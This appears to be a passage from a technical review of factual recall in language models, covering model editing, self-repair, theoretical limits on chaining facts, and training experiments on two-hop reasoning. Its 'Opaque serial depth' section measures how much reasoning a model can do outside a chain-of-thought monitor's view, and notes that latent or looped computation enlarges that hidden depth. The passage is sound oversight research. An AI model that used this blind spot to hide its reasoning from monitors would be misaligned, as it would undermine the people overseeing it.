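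In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues searched for activation directions that would swap one fact for another, such as one landmark's city for another's. Patching along these directions often changed the model's answer. But the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and replacing the layer's whole activation had a negligible effect.

ROME's edits can work in nearly the same way. ROME replaces W with W + Λuᵀ, which adds (uᵀx)Λ to the layer's output. Subtracting (dᵀx)d from the activation x, where d can have any length, adds −(dᵀx)Wd. The two changes match if Wd points along Λ and dᵀx is proportional to −uᵀx. The disconnected part of d makes this possible because it can be adjusted to better meet the second condition without changing Wd. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the resulting intervention closely matched ROME's effect. Without the disconnected part,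 every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

Those layers are above layer 15, where Meng and colleagues' traces of the same model peaked. The result therefore explains how ROME can succeed at layers where the fact supposedly isn't stored, but it doesn't show that the traced layers play no part in recall. Makelov and colleagues don't count the dormant pathway as a fault in the edit, since an edit is meant to change the model. But the edit's success doesn't show that the layer held the fact.

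In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept, and they attribute the examples to how the patches were trained and evaluated. Makelov and colleagues had conceded that there was no settled definition of the true explanation, and that a layer might contain two active signals that cancel out. They thought such cancellation unlikely, partly because they could find directions that met their definition of an illusion even after replacing an MLP layer's weights with random numbers. The dispute is mainly about how to interpret the patches. On either interpretation, a patch or edit can change an answer through a layer whose net contribution to it was close to zero.

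### Knowledge neurons

Some researchers have made the stronger claim that two to five MLP neurons hold a fact. These "knowledge neurons" are the ones whose activation most affects the probability of the answer, according to a gradient-based score. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, the search found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". By the usual measures, grammar was as localised as facts.

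Setting the plural neuron to zero made "these" and other plural words less likely. It also reduced the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun but occurs more often with plurals. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Suppressing the neurons also had a limited effect, changing the model's choice between the right and wrong forms in at most 5.2 percent of cases. Reported success rates for factual edits with this method range from 1.7 to 48 percent, depending on the model and dataset.

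ROME changes the answer far more reliably, so Niu and colleagues tested it on related statements instead. After an edit to GPT-2 XL that changed Canada's capital to Rome, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, the edits worked on the original prompt in at least 96 percent of cases but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. The researchers concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

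The reversed statements are weak evidence for that conclusion. A model could store a real fact in one direction only, and Meng and colleagues had already reported that their edits don't carry over to the reverse. Synonyms are a better test, because the direction stays the same and only the subject's wording changes. ROME's formula would predict this failure if "toothache" and "tooth pain" produce different keys. The failure shows how narrow the edit is, but the original knowledge about toothache may be broader. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) extends the criticism to negated prompts, where edits also fail, and suggests that methods that look for the easiest way to produce a target word may find shortcuts unrelated to its meaning.

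### Self-repair

Self-repair complicates what seems a more direct test of where a fact is, which is to remove a component and measure the damage. Later layers often make up for part of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They measured how much each layer's output directly added to the answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Then they replaced that output with one from an unrelated prompt and measured how far the logit fell.

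Disabling a layer should lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, because later layers also lose input they depend on. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

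Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. Part of the repair, perhaps about 30 percent, occurs because the model rescales the final vector to a standard size before decoding. Removing a head's output usually shortens that vector, so the rescaling magnifies what is left. Opposing neurons account for another part. If a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. The amount of repair varied so much from token to token that Rushing and Nanda doubted there was a single explanation.

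Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later parts of a model oppose a component all along, and that removing the component only releases this opposition. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and changed the signal of one or two key neurons in steps, from its normal value to the opposite one. If a backup switched on only after damage, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions of 68 of 81 later units, such as single neurons, changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of these 68 worked against the key neurons. The team had selected units linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not apply to factual recall in general.

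Self-repair makes it hard to tell from an experiment where a fact is stored. If either of two routes can supply "Seattle", removing one changes little and makes it look unimportant, even though restoring that route alone would recover the answer and make it look like the place where the fact is stored. Hochman and colleagues found that most facts have a backup route, which suggests that this problem is common. Testing components one at a time can also miss the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small, eight of which earlier work had identified as backups for a task about names. When the heads were removed one at a time, a known backup ranked above another head 60 percent of the time, not much better than chance. When the ranking took account of how much the heads' importance grew after the three main heads were removed, the figure was 94 percent.

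The effect can also occur when a component is altered but not removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found similar compensation in Pythia-410M after rounding the weights of some attention heads to four bits.

### Models whose storage site is known

In all these tests, nobody knows where the fact really is. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, and restricted training on each group of profiles to its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. Then they tested unlearning methods, which try to remove chosen information from a model. One was AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT.

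One test measured how well a method's changes distinguished the weights that held the information from other weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three existing methods scored 0.515, while a simple method given the location of the right weights scored 0.915. The simple method also best resisted attempts to recover the addresses by briefly training the model on other people's details. For numerical details, though, one existing method resisted equally well without finding the right weights.

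A model probably wouldn't store facts in random weights scattered across the network on its own, and the team didn't run causal tracing. Still, the experiment suggests that knowing where information is stored helps to erase it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) found similar evidence for natural facts. It compared edits to components chosen by tracing with edits to the MLP layers that look facts up, and the edits to the lookup layers were more robust. For athletes' sports, earlier detailed analysis had identified those layers. However, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) conclude from controlled experiments in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that finding and modifying specific parameters is not an effective way to remove knowledge. These results are compatible if the usual methods find the wrong weights, or if most natural facts are too spread out for any small set of weights to hold them.

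### What a successful edit proves

A successful single-fact edit proves that changing a layer's output for one subject is enough to change the answer to a prompt and, usually, to its paraphrases. It is weak evidence that the layer held the original fact, because ROME succeeds in almost every layer of GPT-J that Hase and colleagues tried. It also doesn't prove that the original fact is gone. For example, the edited model stated that Ottawa is Canada's capital.

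An edit that works in one place and fails elsewhere would be better evidence that a fact is stored there, as would an erasure that holds however the question is worded and survives further training. Without such evidence, the model may still be able to retrieve the old fact by another route, and may give the old answer when a question requires that fact as one step in a chain.

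## Theory: what a fixed stack of layers can chain

Two-hop questions would be a problem even if every fact sat in one identifiable layer. In the Space Needle example, a layer that stores "Seattle is in Washington" can use that fact only if an earlier layer has supplied Seattle. If a later layer supplies Seattle, the model could answer each single question correctly and still fail on the two-hop question.

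### The order of the layers

A toy model shows how often this would happen. The model has 10 layers, each fact is stored in one layer at random, and a chain works only if each fact is in a later layer than the fact before it. Two facts can be placed in 100 ways, and the second fact is in a later layer in 45 of them, so 45 percent of two-hop chains can run in one pass. Three facts can be placed in 1,000 ways, and 120 of these are in increasing order, so 12 percent of three-hop chains can run in one pass.

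Adding layers barely helps, because the facts spread over the new layers too. However many layers there are, the share stays below one half for two hops and one sixth for three. If each fact is stored only once, no arrangement of the facts makes every chain work. Suppose Ann gives a present to Ben, Ben gives one to Chloe, and Chloe gives one to Ann. To work out who Ann's recipient gives to, the model needs Ann's fact to sit below Ben's. The same question about Ben requires Ben's fact to sit below Chloe's, and the question about Chloe requires Chloe's to sit below Ann's. These three requirements can't all be met, so the model must fail at least one of the questions.

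Recurrent depth removes most of the problem. It means running the same transformer layers more than once per token, and models that do this are also called looped transformers. On the second pass, the output of layer 10 goes back into layer 1, so a fact in any layer can follow a fact in any other. Every two-hop chain now works. A three-hop chain fails only if neither of its two steps goes up the stack, because each step that stays level or goes down needs a new pass. That happens in 220 of the 1,000 placements, so 78 percent of three-hop chains work. A stack of 20 different layers does the same amount of computation as 10 layers run twice, but it does far worse:

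| Toy model | Two-hop chains that work | Three-hop chains that work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 layers, one pass | 45% | 12% |
| 20 layers, one pass | 47.5% | 14% |
| 10 layers, run twice | 100% | 78% |
| 10 layers, facts in only 6 of them | 42% | 9% |
| 10 layers, two copies of each fact in random layers | 80% | 42% |
| 10 layers, each fact spread over 3 neighbouring layers | 23% | 0.8% |

The last three rows change assumptions that don't hold in real models. Packing the facts into fewer layers makes chaining harder, so a stricter version of the localised account predicts more failures. If all facts sat in a single layer, no chain would work in one pass. But Hochman and colleagues found that most facts have a backup route, and adding a second copy of each fact to the toy model nearly doubles the share of two-hop chains that work. They also found that most facts need several layers, and the last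 row assumes that the second lookup can't begin until the first has finished. That is probably too strict, since a partly formed "Seattle" may be enough to start the second lookup.

Parallel recall is harder to reconcile with this account. The early layers add many attributes of the Space Needle to its vector at once, and if Washington is one of them, the model would need no second lookup in a later layer. Later measurements inside models are also evidence against a strict layer order, and researchers have tested the argument more directly by forcing facts into suitable layers during training. The toy model still shows that knowing each fact does not guarantee being able to combine them, but for these reasons its percentages are not predictions for any real model.

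### Facts stated in the prompt

Most formal results about chaining concern facts given in the prompt. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies prompts that list everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and end with a question such as "what is the profession of John's mother?" The answer is f(g(x)), where x is John, g gives a person's mother and f gives a person's profession. The paper proves that a single attention layer can't answer such questions reliably once the lists are long enough.

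The proof treats the layer as three people. Grace knows the list of mothers, Faye knows the list of professions, and Xavier has to give the answer. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. But Faye doesn't know that the question is about Helen, so her message has to give everyone's profession. With n people and n possible professions, this takes n log₂ n bits.

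An attention layer has much less room than that. What a head passes on is a weighted average, and Faye's tokens contribute only two things to it: their weighted sum, which is d numbers, and their total weight, which is one number. With H heads and p bits per number, Faye's message is at most H(d + 1)p bits long. The layer must therefore make mistakes whenever

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer, each with 128 numbers, usually stored at 16 bits. That comes to 66,048 bits, so the theorem applies to one layer of this size from about 5,300 people. It guarantees only a modest error rate, which is at least R / (3n log₂ n) averaged over random lists and questions, where R is the shortfall in bits. For 10,000 people, the layer gets at least 17 percent of questions wrong, and the bound stays below one third however many people there are.

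The theorem depends more on a token not knowing where to attend than on chaining. Peng and colleagues point out that g hardly matters, since the proof doesn't count Grace's message toward the communication limit. Their argument also covers a prompt that lists many birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. In one layer, that token has to set its attention weights before it has received the name Einstein from elsewhere in the prompt, so it can't yet tell which birthplace to attend to. A second layer can remove this bottleneck. The bound also doesn't cover facts stored in the weights. The proof allows any computation after the attention step, so an MLP layer that already contained everyone's profession could supply the answer.

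*Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the one-layer result to state-space models, an alternative to transformers that carries a running summary from each token to the next. Peng and colleagues also proved that when a single layer has to apply a function repeatedly, the number of chain-of-thought steps it needs grows at least as fast as √(n / Hdp). The proof uses chains whose length grows at the same rate, so in effect the layer can't work through a long chain in only a few written steps.

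Limits for several layers are much harder to prove. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave the first one that doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. They showed that a transformer with L layers can't compose L functions stated in the prompt if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt in tokens. One more layer is enough to make the task easy, with a size that grows only as a power of log n. So is chain of thought, which lets even a one-layer model do it in L written steps.

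The order of the prompt makes the task hard. The function that the model must apply last comes first, and the query comes at the end. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the tokens that describe that function can't use the intermediate results that determine which of its values matters. Chen and colleagues show, layer by layer, that many different versions of the unread functions would have led to the same messages so far. After L layers, there are still versions with different answers that produce the same output at the final token.

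In models where every token can attend to every other, a number of layers proportional to log L is enough, because the model can combine neighbouring functions in pairs. Each position first computes two steps, then uses other positions' results to extend this to four steps, and then eight. The model therefore doesn't always need a separate layer for each hop, even when it has memorised nothing in advance.

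Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated how long a prompt would have to be for the bound of Chen and colleagues to apply to real models. For the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B, it would need about 10^(10^34) tokens. The number of layers is not the only reason, since a model with just two layers, each the size of Llama 3.1 8B's, would still need 65,536^256 tokens, or about 10^1233. The theorem shows that depth matters in principle, but it doesn't rule out anything for any model or prompt that could exist.

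### Facts stored in the weights

Ravfogel and colleagues study a setting closer to factual recall, in which a model memorises N subjects and R relations. Each relation pairs every subject with a different subject at random. A question gives a starting subject and k relations to follow, as in "the mother of the wife of x". They ask how large the model must be to answer every such question without chain of thought.

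Let D be the number of bits in one token's embedding, the vector the token starts out with, and W the number of bits in the attention and MLP weights. The theorem states that

W ≥ max(B_global, B_local) − R·D

B_global = (R − 1)N log₂(N/e) − N·D

B_local = m[R^k(log₂ N − 1) − D]

where m is N / (2R^(2k)), rounded down. Both terms come from counting. A model with a given number of bits can represent only so many different sets of facts, and B_global is what remains for the weights to store after the embeddings have stored their share. B_local comes from subjects whose chains of facts don't overlap. A subject has R^k possible k-hop questions, and whatever its embedding can't hold, the weights must supply.

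This gives a trade-off between the embeddings and the rest of the model. If the embeddings are small, the weights must store the facts. If one embedding can hold the answers to all R^k questions about its subject, the theorem sets no lower bound on what the weights must store. Between these extremes, the lower bound is roughly N / R^k bits, though Ravfogel and colleagues suspect the true requirement is higher.

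They also describe models that show what can work:

| Construction | Layers | Size of each token's vector | Width of MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact table in every layer | k | k + log N + log R | N·R |
| Precomputed answers | k | R^k log N + k | R^k log N |
| Chain of thought | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

The sizes leave out constant factors. The fact table solves the layer-order problem most directly, by giving every layer its own copy of all the facts, so that each layer does one hop. This is the extreme case of the redundancy in the toy model, and it takes a lot of storage because the model holds every fact k times.

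With precomputed answers, the model avoids looking up the second fact. The starting subject's vector already contains a tree of all the answers one hop away, two hops away, and so on. Each layer uses one more relation from the question to discard the branches that don't match. For the Space Needle, the vector would hold Seattle and Seattle's state and mayor before the model had processed the relations in the question. The number of stored answers grows exponentially with the number of hops, since ten relations give 100 answers at two hops and 1,000 at three.

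With chain of thought, the model needs only enough capacity for a single hop, however long the chain is. When the model writes an intermediate answer, the answer becomes a token, and that token's embedding supplies the facts one hop further on. In the toy model, writing "Seattle" sends the computation back to the first layer with Seattle as the new subject.

In a realistic case with a million subjects, ten relations and two hops, the theorem's lower bound doesn't constrain the weights. The tree of answers in B_local takes about 1,900 bits, and an embedding with 4,096 entries of 16 bits has 65,536, so B_local is negative. With embeddings this large, B_global is negative too. A three-hop tree of about 19,000 bits would also fit in the embedding, but a four-hop tree of about 189,000 bits would not.

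A trained model doesn't necessarily store the answers in its embeddings, even if they have room. Most names, such as "Space Needle", consist of several tokens and so have no embedding of their own. For these names, the early layers would have to build the tree from what the weights store, which brings back part of the requirement that the theorem lets embeddings meet. However, random pairings are the worst case. Real facts overlap heavily (every landmark in Seattle is in the same state, for example), so a model may be able to store them in much less space.

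### Long chains and unproven conjectures

Stronger limits apply to long chains, but they depend on conjectures about computation in general. Peng and colleagues start by observing that a program can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers using very little working memory, proportional to the logarithm of the prompt's length. This assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than that logarithm. Problems solvable with this little memory form the class L. The class NL also allows the program to make lucky guesses, and P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that both NL and P are larger than L.

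If they are right, some kinds of reasoning are beyond any such transformer once the prompt is long enough. Unless L = NL, the theorem rules out derivability, which asks whether any sequence of allowed steps leads from a given starting point to a given goal. Unless L = P, it also rules out checking whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent.

Following an ordinary chain of facts is easier than deciding derivability. If every person has exactly one mother, a program can follow the chain while remembering only the current person and the number of steps left, so the argument from memory doesn't rule this task out. Peng and colleagues note that their result applies only when the chain is longer than about log N for a prompt of N tokens. For 1,000 tokens that is roughly ten steps, taking logarithms to base two and ignoring constant factors. Questions with two or three hops are well below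 that length.

Many new proofs in complexity theory appeared in 2026, but none of the major ones settles these assumptions. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists an OpenAI proof that randomness adds nothing to what a program can do in logarithmic memory, but that proof doesn't compare L with NL or P. In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), and even a proof that P ≠ NP would not separate L from P.

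In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that one standard logic problem always takes exponential time to solve (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). None of this section's theorems about transformers relies on it. The bounds on composing functions and the trade-off of Ravfogel and colleagues don't rely on any conjecture.

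### Opaque serial depth

Layers differ in how much step-by-step computation they do, so counting them is a crude way to measure how much a model can do. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a more exact measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They want to know how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, because people who monitor the model's chain of thought can't see that reasoning.

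Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of simple operations, each needing the result of the one before, between two points in the model's computation that a person can interpret. A simple operation is one such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a function to one number. In an ordinary language model, the interpretable points are the tokens. Operations that can run in parallel don't add to the depth, so adding up 1,024 numbers takes only ten steps if the numbers are added in pairs, then the results are added in pairs, and so on. The definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large network, so the published numbers are upper bounds.

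For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound rises from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Each step is a single arithmetic operation, and one fact lookup takes many of them, so the bound can't be read as a number of hops. A longer prompt raises it very little. For the largest model the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling T adds only 20 steps.

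The architecture makes a much bigger difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. The same automatic method gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. But the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, and they measured it on sequences of 512 tokens, so the design isn't the only difference.

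Recurrent depth raises the bound in proportion to the number of passes, because each pass starts from the result of the last. Latent chain of thought does the same by feeding the model's final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. If a person can't interpret those vectors, 100 such steps allow roughly 100 times the uninterpretable depth. Looped models keep the passes within a single token, and researchers have trained some on two-hop questions.

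### What remains open for short chains

None of these theorems rules out two-hop answers in a model with dozens of layers, and most put no limit on such a model. If a current model knows two facts but can't combine them in one pass, the cause is unlikely to be too little depth and more likely to be which layers training stored the facts in. The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training on ordinary text will produce them. If the training text only ever gives "Seattle is in Washington" as a separate statement, nothing obvious would lead the model to store a second copy in a later layer.

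Kurtulush's experiments show that serial steps matter in practice, though mostly in arithmetic. Three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered benchmark questions either directly or with chain of thought. On grade-school maths problems, Qwen2.5 7B scored 23 percent directly and 91 percent with written steps. On two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, written steps added at most 4.6 percentage points for any model. Direct accuracy also fell as problems needed more steps, while accuracy with chain of thought stayed about the same. This makes it less likely that the longer problems were harder in other ways. But Kurtulush matched the benchmarks to theoretical categories by judgement, and another language model's labels for individual questions agreed poorly with those matches.

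The possible arrangements of facts lead to different predictions for two-hop questions. If each fact has a single copy in an arbitrary layer, a model should be able to chain some pairs of facts but not others, even when it knows all the facts equally well. If the model stores precomputed answers, they should be readable from the subject's vector before the question names the second relation. If training copies facts into later layers, it should mainly copy those that the training data uses as second hops.

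## Training experiments: when models learn to chain two facts

These predictions are hard to test on real facts, because a model may have memorised the answers to two-hop questions. To keep those answers out of the training data, some researchers teach invented facts to an existing language model, and others train small models from scratch on an artificial world.

### Invented facts in existing models

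For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 sets of facts about fictional couples. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 30 paraphrases of a question and answer about each fact. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with chain of thought, to give the models examples of chaining. For the other 243, the training data included only the single facts, and the team tested the models on the two-hop questions.

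All four models learned the single facts, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they first wrote out the spouse's name. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance. The two open models assigned the right answer about the same probability as a random answer from the test set, and this hardly changed during training. The paper's original title called this the two-hop curse, in which a model that learns A → B and B → C does not learn A → C.

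Layer order could explain part of this, but if it were the only obstacle, about half of the chains should still work. To test the explanation directly, Balesni and colleagues forced the facts into the right order in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. They trained it in three stages:

1. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts, such as who Russ is married to.
2. They trained only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, such as where Hay was born.
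3. They trained all layers on the two-hop questions from the 450 demonstration sets.

They ran the stages twice to limit how much the model forgot between stages. The probability of the correct answers to the test questions rose slightly but stayed close to chance, so misplaced storage is not the whole cause.

The test has two weaknesses. First, staged training made the model worse at recalling the single facts and at chaining them in writing, though it could still do both to some extent. Second, the method controls which weights change but not when the model finishes a lookup. In the three-stage account of recall, attention heads in the middle and upper layers extract the answer. The name "Hay" might therefore become available only after the layers that hold Hay's birthplace, even if the lower layers store the marriage. The experiment shows that storing the facts in the right order is not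 enough, but a late first lookup could still contribute to the failure.

Balesni and colleagues also tried to make the first lookup happen early. They added a training objective that pushed the layer-10 vector at the end of the phrase describing the spouse to represent the spouse's name. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment can't show whether representing the bridge entity early would have been enough for the model to chain the two facts.

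### When existing models succeed

Llama 3 8B did better than chance when the two facts appeared one after the other in the same training document. Accuracy fell when facts about three other couples separated them, and it fell to chance with ten other couples. The above-chance results may not show chaining, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach the model to link the two directly. The model also did better than chance without any training when the prompt stated the facts, mixed with facts about ten other couples.

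The clearest success came from combining an invented fact with a natural one. For example, the team taught the model that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, then asked who created that language. No text could have linked her to Scala's creator. Over 17 sets of facts, the model recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the natural ones. It answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions directly. If it had chained every pair of facts it recalled, it would have answered about 65 percent, so the model can chain facts in a single pass but often fails to.

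Balesni and colleagues suggest that the cause is a mismatch between two representations of the bridge entity. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to output Hay, and training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to look up a city when Hay is the input. Nothing in training requires the internal vector that leads to the output "Hay" to work as an input for the second lookup.

They concede that this does not explain why natural facts are different. One possibility is that Scala appeared in many pretraining sentences, as both subject and answer, whereas Hay appeared in only two facts. The experiment also leaves open whether a natural first fact would combine with an invented second one.

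### Small models trained from scratch

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an 8-layer transformer on random facts about 2,000 entities, with 20 facts linking each entity to others. The training data included all 40,000 facts, but its two-hop examples used only 95 percent of them. We can call these practised facts, and the other 5 percent, which appeared in training only on their own, isolated facts.

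After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly, but it correctly answered at most 9.2 percent of new two-hop questions about practised facts. It approached 100 percent only after about 50 times as many steps. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking. On questions that combined two isolated facts, the model showed no progress even after 2 million steps.

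The ratio of two-hop examples to practised facts determined the length of the delay. At 18 examples per fact, the model reached 96.7 percent on new questions before it finished learning the training data. More data at the same ratio did not shorten the delay.

Wang and colleagues used activation patching and decoded intermediate vectors, and found that the trained model had the bridge entity by layer 5 and looked up the second fact in the layers above. This requires a second copy of that fact in the upper layers. They argue that the model switches to this method because it takes less storage. At 7.2 two-hop examples per practised fact, the model would have to memorise 273,600 two-hop answers on top of the 40,000 facts, whereas two copies of every fact come to only 80,000. But no training example uses an isolated fact as a second hop, so training doesn't lead the model to store a copy of it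 in the upper layers. This matches the prediction that training copies mainly the facts needed in later layers.

The same kind of model did learn to compare two entities' attributes, even when the facts were isolated. A comparison also takes two lookups, but neither depends on the other's result, so the model can do both in the same layers.

### Which hop fails

In Wang and colleagues' hardest test, both facts were isolated. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment but tested each combination of practised and isolated facts separately. The model learned to answer when both facts were practised and, later, when only the first was isolated. It never learned to answer when the second was isolated, even after 3.5 million steps.

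To see why an isolated first fact did not matter, the team replaced the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 with the vector for the same entity from a different fact, then checked whether the model still gave the right answer. Early in training it usually didn't. Later, vectors for the same entity became interchangeable, first those from practised facts and then those from isolated ones. Accuracy on the corresponding two-hop questions rose at about the same time.

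The second hop fails because training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to look facts up. When the model recalls a single fact, its lower layers do the lookup, and the upper layers only convert the result into an output, which is a nearly linear step. Blocking attention to the subject in layers 6 to 8 barely affected single-fact recall, but blocking those layers' attention to the bridge entity's position reduced two-hop accuracy almost to zero. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers to answer isolated facts from layer-5 vectors instead of tokens, accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question that the model had failed.

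Their other remedy was a looped model, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. This makes every stored fact available for the second hop and pushes the model to represent a bridge entity the same way as an entity it has just read. The cosine similarity between these two representations was about zero in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped model (1 means the vectors point in the same direction).

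| Training method | Only second fact isolated | Only first fact isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost 0% | Over 80% | Almost 0% |
| Extra training of the upper half on all single facts | Nearly 100% | About 6% | About 4% |
| Looped | 97% | 97% | 84% |

(The paper's appendix gives lower figures for a looped model, 80 and 60 percent in the last two columns.)

The experiment in the middle row helps separate the effect of storage order from that of representation format. The team fed the input vectors for each fact directly into the fifth layer and trained the upper half to answer, which gave the upper half its own copy of every fact. When the first fact was practised, the model chained it with an isolated second fact almost every time. When both facts were isolated, the model almost always failed, even though it had the same copies. This is probably because the upper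 half could use the bridge entity's vector only when the first fact was practised. Zhang and colleagues think the two kinds of training interfered with each other. When they trained the two halves separately, the last two figures rose to 25 and 15 percent.

The looped model's advantage was smaller in more realistic settings. A Llama-style version answered 54 percent of the questions correctly when both facts were isolated. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the looped model answered 66 percent correctly and the other design 62 percent.

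### When looping is not enough

Zhang and Chen (2026) set a harder test in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. They divided 1,000 entities into two groups with no facts connecting them and gave two-hop examples for only one group, so no entity in the other group served as a bridge in training. In the earlier experiments, isolated facts involved entities that other examples used as bridges. Zhang and Chen also used fewer two-hop examples, with two per fact in the first group compared with 7.2 in the work of Zhang and colleagues.

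Neither a plain looped model nor an ordinary 8-layer model ever answered more than 1.2 percent of the questions about the second group correctly. Zhang and Chen attribute the looped model's failure to the second pass receiving the bridge entity as an internal vector. They built a family of models called Baton, in which the first pass predicts a token and the second pass receives that token's input embedding. This resembles chain of thought, except that the model writes nothing. When training scored only the final answer, two of the three Baton designs answered 98 to 100 percent of the questions correctly at their best.

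Language models normally learn to predict every token, which conflicts with working out the intermediate fact in Zhang and Chen's sentences, which have the form "Ann's mother's birthplace is". The conflict is not apparent when the wording is "the birthplace of the mother of Ann". After "Ann's mother's", the model has to predict "birthplace" at the same position where one of the Baton designs should work out who the mother is. When trained on every token, that design never answered more than 1 percent of the questions correctly. When the researchers removed only this prediction from the training objective, its accuracy peaked at 81 to 98 percent in all four runs, but then fell to between 1 and 13 percent.

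Another Baton design computes the bridge entity in a separate stream of vectors that has no prediction target of its own. When trained on every token, it reached an average peak of 78 percent and then also declined. During the decline it could still recall both facts but failed at the second hop. Wang and colleagues trained their models only on the final answer, so their results may overstate what ordinary language-model training would produce.

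### A shortcut that looks like chaining

A much smaller change to the training data can also help. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added examples in which the model reads a bridge entity and repeats it. In the couples example, the input "Hay" has the answer "Hay". A small GPT-2 model trained on no two-hop questions answered them only when its training data included these examples.

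They explain this with a model too simple to take two steps. Each input token has a row of scores for the possible outputs, and the model adds these rows together. Suppose there are two couples, and the possible outputs are Hay, Knight, Showing and Crystal, in that order. Knight is the corresponding spouse in the second couple, and Crystal is Knight's birthplace. Because of the repetition example and the birthplace fact, Hay's row should have high scores for both Hay and Showing, say (1, 0, 1, 0). Russ's row only needs a high score for Hay, so it can be (1, 0, x, 0) for any x. The other couple's rows follow the same pattern.

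For models of this kind, training tends towards weights with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and is lower when rows share patterns. For these four rows it is

2√(5 − 2x + x²)

This falls from 4.47 at x = 0 to its minimum of 4 at x = 1, where Russ's row is identical to Hay's and so also favours Showing. The word for "birthplace" raises the scores of all cities equally, so the model answers "Showing" without using Hay as an intermediate step.

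Without the repetition example, Hay's score for itself can take any value y, and the norm becomes 2√(4 + (x − y)²) as long as xy is at most 1. Setting both x and y to 0 then gives the same norm as setting both to 1, so minimising the norm does not favour linking Russ to Showing. Lin and colleagues prove that the model gets the two-hop questions wrong in their full version of this case.

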